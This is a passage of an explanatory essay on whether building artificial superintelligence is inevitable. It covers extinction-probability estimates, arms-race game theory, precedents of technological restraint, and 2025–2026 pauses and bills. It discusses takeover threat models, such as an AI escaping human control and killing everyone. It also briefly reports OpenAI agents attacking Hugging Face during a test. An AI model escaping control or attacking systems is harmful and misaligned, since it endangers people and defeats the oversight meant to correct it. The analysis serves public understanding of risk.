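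| Geoffrey Hinton | quoted in September 2026 | "p(doom)" | 10–20% | not defined |
| Roman Yampolskiy | quoted in September 2026 | "p(doom)" | 99.99% | not defined |

The last two rows use "p(doom)", the industry's shorthand for the probability of an AI disaster. Axios notes that some people use it to mean the chance that everyone dies, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. The tournament also defined "extinction" broadly, counting any outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors.

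Superforecasters are people with unusually good records of prediction. By their figures, fewer than one in five AI disasters that killed a tenth of humanity would go on to kill everyone, which fits RAND's view that the last survivors are the hardest to kill. But they earned those records on questions that were settled within months or a few years, and no one has a record of predicting extinctions.

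Answers to the AI Impacts surveys depended on how the question was worded. Researchers who were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or disempowerment gave a median of 5%. A different group, asked how likely this was to happen through loss of control of AI, gave a median of 10%. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

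Figures also change as people repeat them. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) refers to a more than 10% chance that everyone will be dead by the next World Cup. Coxon had given the end of the decade as a date but no probability, and Hubinger had given 10% for the next ten years.

Hubinger's estimate is high even compared with those of other people worried about AI, because it covers only deaths and only one decade. By 2036, a sufficiently powerful AI would have to arrive, escape human control and kill everyone. If those three steps were equally likely, each would need a probability of at least 46% to match the estimate. The forecasts of rapid progress make the first step believable. There is much less support for the third happening by 2036, since an AI that had taken control would have no need to hurry.

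Hinton says anyone who gives such a figure is "just making a wild guess", including himself. The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closest to the truth, but that the wide spread of predictions shows "we are clueless". The highest figure in the table is about 260 times the lowest, so she is right that we can't use the figures to settle how likely extinction is. They are still useful for deciding whether to take the risk seriously, because even a 0.38% chance of losing 8.3 billion people is equivalent, on average, to about 32 million deaths.

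## Is the path to superintelligence inevitable?

People could avoid the dangers of an ASI by never building one. Some technologists and philosophers think this isn't a real option, because someone will eventually build an ASI even if everyone else decides not to. If they are right, people can still influence when it is built and what goals it has.

### The completion conjecture

The most general argument for inevitability is Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture: unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. A technology is possible in this sense if physical laws and material constraints allow it. The conjecture gives no date for when this will happen.

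Bostrom argues that a neglected technology gets easier to develop as the rest of science advances. If every government stopped research on ASI but allowed work on chips, software and neuroscience to continue, each advance in those fields would make an ASI easier to build, until even a tiny effort would be enough. The ban would delay ASI, but governments would have to enforce it against more and more people who could break it.

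The conjecture could be false in two ways. A possible technology might be too difficult for people ever to develop. Or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even though other research continued. A lasting ban on ASI would be an example of the second, so using the conjecture to prove that such a ban would fail assumes the conclusion. Bostrom allows that someone might find the basic idea plausible and still look for exceptions.

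People may not use a capability even after they obtain it. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although nine now have them. This precedent is less reassuring for ASI, because people might lose control of one just by switching it on to test it.

### Sutton's argument

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Richard Sutton gave a four-part argument that AIs or enhanced humans will inevitably take over from ordinary humans:

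1. No government or organisation runs the world, and people don't agree on how anyone should run it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton doesn't expect this soon. NUS News reports his view that superintelligent agents will take several decades to create.

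His first premise explains why stopping would be difficult, but countries have held back from some technologies without a world government. The second and third assume that researchers will be free to keep trying, which is the point in dispute. The idea behind the fourth is that intelligence brings dominance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google objected to equating the two in a reply to one of Sutton's talks, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* The most intelligent people rarely run countries, for example. But the differences between people are small compared with the difference between humans and chimpanzees, so the fourth premise is more plausible for an ASI than for a clever person.

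Sutton also says that any change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with inevitability, since a change that people can refuse might not happen. Part of his argument is that nobody will coordinate a refusal, and he doesn't want a central authority to try. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) argues against centralised control based on fear and for decentralised cooperation.

### The race to build it first

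Politicians and companies most often argue that if they stop, a rival will build ASI instead. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, tests this with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI, which costs one unit. If either builds, both lose everything they have, ten units each, with probability p. If they survive, a lone builder takes the other player's ten units, but if both built, neither takes anything.

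A player who builds alone gains ten units with probability 1 − p, loses ten with probability p, and pays one unit for building. On average this comes to

10(1 − p) − 10p − 1 = 9 − 20p

If both players build, each gets −1 − 10p on average. If only one builds, the other always loses ten units, either to the disaster or to the winner. If neither builds, both get zero. Grace calculates these payoffs for a 50% chance of disaster, and the table adds other values.

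| Estimated danger (p) | Build alone | Both build | Stay out while the other builds | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | −2 | −10 | build, whatever the other does |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 | do the same as the other |
| 80% | −7 | −9 | −10 | do the same as the other |
| 95% | −10 | −10.5 | −10 | stay out, whatever the other does |

Below a danger of 45%, the players are in a true arms race, where each does better by building even though both would be better off if neither did. Above 90%, neither has any reason to build. Between those values, a player should build only if the other is likely enough to. A 20% chance that the rival will build is enough to justify building when the danger is 50%, but the chance has to be above 87.5% when the danger is 80%. In this range, inspections could stop a race just by showing each side that the other is not building.

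The players may also disagree about the danger. If one puts it at 20% and the other at 60%, the optimist will build regardless, and the pessimist, knowing this, will build too. One confident company or government could therefore draw rivals who are more worried into a race.

Grace made up the payoffs, and the results depend on them. If extinction were ten times as bad as losing to the rival, building alone would be worthwhile only when the danger was below about 8%. At a danger of 10%, which is close to many estimates from AI researchers, a player should not build if the rival has less than a 20% chance of building. But a player who was sure that the rival would build should still build at any danger below 90%. The game assumes that a second AI adds no danger. If each AI carried a separate risk, the 90% limit would fall to about 68% in Grace's original version.

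Grace also made a model in which players divide their effort between speed and safety. In one example, unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future, and the rival puts no effort into safety. A player's best response is still to put all its effort into safety, even though this guarantees losing the race, because half the benefit of that work reaches the rival's AI.

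These models show that an arms race depends on what people believe about the danger. They don't show that today's governments and companies would do better by stopping, since many of their leaders think the danger is low and the prize enormous. But companies' decision to race doesn't prove that racing is in their interests. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares them to cities that hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates because other cities are doing the same, though nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers.

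Saying that ASI is inevitable can also make it more likely, because it makes each competitor more confident that the others will build it. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* accuses the industry of using alarming predictions to shift the question from whether to build such AI to how to build it. This may be unfair to people who sincerely fear ASI, but the industry does benefit if everyone stops asking whether to build it. Common Dreams reported in November 2026 that even Meta's Alexandr Wang had urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, though he did not say that Meta would slow down.

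### Technologies that people refused or delayed

People have held back from many technologies that looked valuable. Grace's examples include human cloning and the genetic modification of humans. Countries with very different cultures have barely pursued either, even though genetic modification might make a country more competitive and no explicit agreement between them forbids it. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. This counts against the idea that competition always drives countries to develop technologies that could give them an advantage. However, edited children take decades to grow up and the likely gains in intelligence are small, so no government expected a rival to get far ahead.

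Biological weapons are a less encouraging precedent. Most countries have joined the 1972 treaty that bans them, but the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a large secret programme. Grace also suggests that these weapons may not be very useful, in which case giving them up required little restraint.

Cost was a major reason supersonic airliners never became common. Concorde flew passengers until 2003, but only 14 ever entered airline service, and they burned so much fuel that few routes could be profitable. Regulation also limited supersonic flight, but even a long-lasting restriction can turn out to be only a delay. The United States banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973 because of the noise, and in 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban.

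AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, has studied such cases in more detail. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) describes lessons from three of them: nuclear power, vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and geoengineering. Geoengineering means deliberately cooling the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It might be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost only a thousandth as much, but opposition from scientists and activists has prevented most research. In the United States, safety oversight made nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build.

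Korzekwa concludes that social norms can be very powerful, especially when enforceable rules support them. But he sees a major weakness in the evidence. The benefits of nuclear power and geoengineering go mostly to the public, as cleaner air or a cooler climate, so companies that held back may not have given up trillions of dollars in profit. Norms can also change quickly. After one prominent climate scientist broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years.

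AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* explains that it searches for cases in which people resisted a valuable technology and leaves out those in which they gave in, so it can't be used to estimate how often restraint succeeds. Its examples disprove the claim that people always build whatever is profitable, but they are much weaker evidence that people could refuse ASI.

### What makes AI harder to stop

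Companies can profit from much more of the value of AI than electricity firms could from the cleaner air that nuclear power brings. Korzekwa also notes that a data centre training a new AI may look much like one updating a search engine, whereas anyone can see a nuclear plant under construction. Partly limiting AI would also achieve less than partly limiting nuclear power. Halving the number of nuclear plants roughly halves the risk of an accident, but a single ASI might cause a global disaster.

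The biggest difference may be how quickly costs fall. The computing needed to match GPT-2 dropped 700-fold in seven years. If training the first ASI would cost $10 billion today and that cost fell at the same rate, it would be about $14 million after seven years and $20,000 after 14. Governments can watch the few organisations that could spend $10 billion, but not everyone who could spend $20,000.

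Restraint is easier now because training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of these chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. The largest data centres draw around a gigawatt of power, which is hard to hide. Governments could require chipmakers to report every large sale and could send inspectors to every large site. Korzekwa expects the lessons of nuclear power to apply better to AI if AI continues to need large facilities and easily tracked equipment.

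A ban might also slow the fall in costs. Nuclear plants got cheaper as builders gained experience until about 1970, when rules and public opposition reduced construction and builders learned less. But improving AI software takes far fewer chips than training the largest models, so some of this progress would continue under a ban that covered only the largest data centres. If companies kept buying chips during a pause, they could also advance suddenly when it ended.

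### Statements, pauses and laws in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. In the institute's poll of American adults, 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The institute was campaigning for a prohibition, and the wording of such questions affects the answers, but wording alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

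AI companies showed in 2026 that they could stop development, at least briefly. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, after further incidents, OpenAI said it would pause other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. By November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so these decisions only delayed its progress.

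Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for a longer slowdown. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve AI more slowly so that safety work can keep up, and on 30 November he published a sequel with proposals for legislation. He considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026) for three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

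Amodei's most distinctive proposal is to limit how fast AI can be used to improve itself. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Safety research could continue during the wait, and regulators could extend the wait. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version and has postponed the main training of its next model from November to January.

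A 90-day wait would allow at most about four such generations a year, while a 14-day wait would allow 26. The rule would matter most if AI had shortened the work on each generation from months to weeks. It would prevent the fastest kind of intelligence explosion, but it wouldn't stop companies from reaching superintelligence. Companies might avoid the wait by improving their models in many small steps, unless regulators counted the total gain.

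Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants the rules to be mandatory, because a single company that ignored them could endanger everyone. He also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race. Anthropic hopes its example will push rivals to adopt better safety practices, but Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's own practices woefully inadequate.

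Governments have done less. In September, Trump and the leaders of several large technology companies signed an accord on AI that includes safety checks by internal and external auditors. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, and CBS News quoted him as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Axios reported that after a summit the same month, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on superintelligence. The talks don't limit what either country can build, but in Grace's game it would help if each side learned how dangerous the other considers AI.

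Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to permanently ban AI that surpasses the human brain in most functions or could threaten humanity, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Under their bill, regulators could break up companies that violated the ban, and executives could go to prison for decades. Companies would also have to suspend work on advanced AI until safety rules were in place. The wording would cause disputes, since someone could argue that existing models already surpass people in most functions. Sanders plans to revive the bill in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress. Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses.

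### Could slow adoption be enough?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity, and reject both the fear of sudden superintelligence and the case for prohibition. They argue that a new method changes society only after companies have turned it into products and people have reorganised their work around them. Factories, for example, took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign buildings laid out for steam engines. If AI spreads at a similar pace, people will have decades to discover problems and adjust the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that make society more resilient, and worry that restricting AI to a few trusted organisations would concentrate power.

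Slow adoption protects well against some dangers, such as a sudden collapse in wages, because hospitals and courts won't hand over their work the day a better model appears. But AI companies adopt their own models very quickly, and self-improvement could happen inside them before most customers had changed how they work. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, so a system can be dangerous before the public adopts it.

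### Would it be a catastrophe never to build one?

Even if people could refuse forever, some think they shouldn't. Bostrom thinks never becoming posthuman could itself be an existential catastrophe. Scott Alexander made a similar argument about ASI in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* in October 2026. He wants to give scientists the time and resources to solve alignment first, but in a passage Torres quotes, he says a permanent ban would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave".

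Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that hampering AI could deprive people of a universal vaccine and other tools against dangers such as pandemics and asteroids. But a ban on superintelligence need not prevent anyone from using more limited AI to design vaccines.

Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how large the other dangers are. Suppose that building an ASI now would carry a 10% risk of extinction, that waiting would reduce this to 5%, and that all other dangers together carry a risk of 0.1% a year, which an aligned ASI would eliminate. Waiting would then improve humanity's chances of survival if it lasted less than about 54 years. If the only other danger were natural disasters, which Toby Ord puts at about one in 10,000 a century, the limit would be about 54,000 years.

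Permanently refusing to build an ASI would be much worse if only an ASI could remove the other dangers. If those dangers carried a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, humanity would have a 90% chance of dying out within about 2,300 years. But people might reduce them in other ways, for example by preparing better for pandemics or by settling other planets.

Delay would also harm people alive today. About 60 million people die each year, and an aligned ASI might save many of them. Grace notes that a later arrival may be fine for future generations, but people now alive could die a few years too early to live without ageing. This gives them a selfish reason to hurry, though it is weaker for young people, who have more years to lose if an ASI kills everyone.

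Torres answers that most people don't share the goals that make a world without ASI look like a failure. They don't want to become uploaded minds, colonise galaxies or hand power to AIs, so they wouldn't see that world as a childhood. Supporters of ASI could reply that people would change their minds if they understood what it offered, but Torres considers this highly dubious. The Future of Life Institute's poll doesn't show who is right, because its 64% combines people who would accept superhuman AI once it was proven safe with people who never want it.
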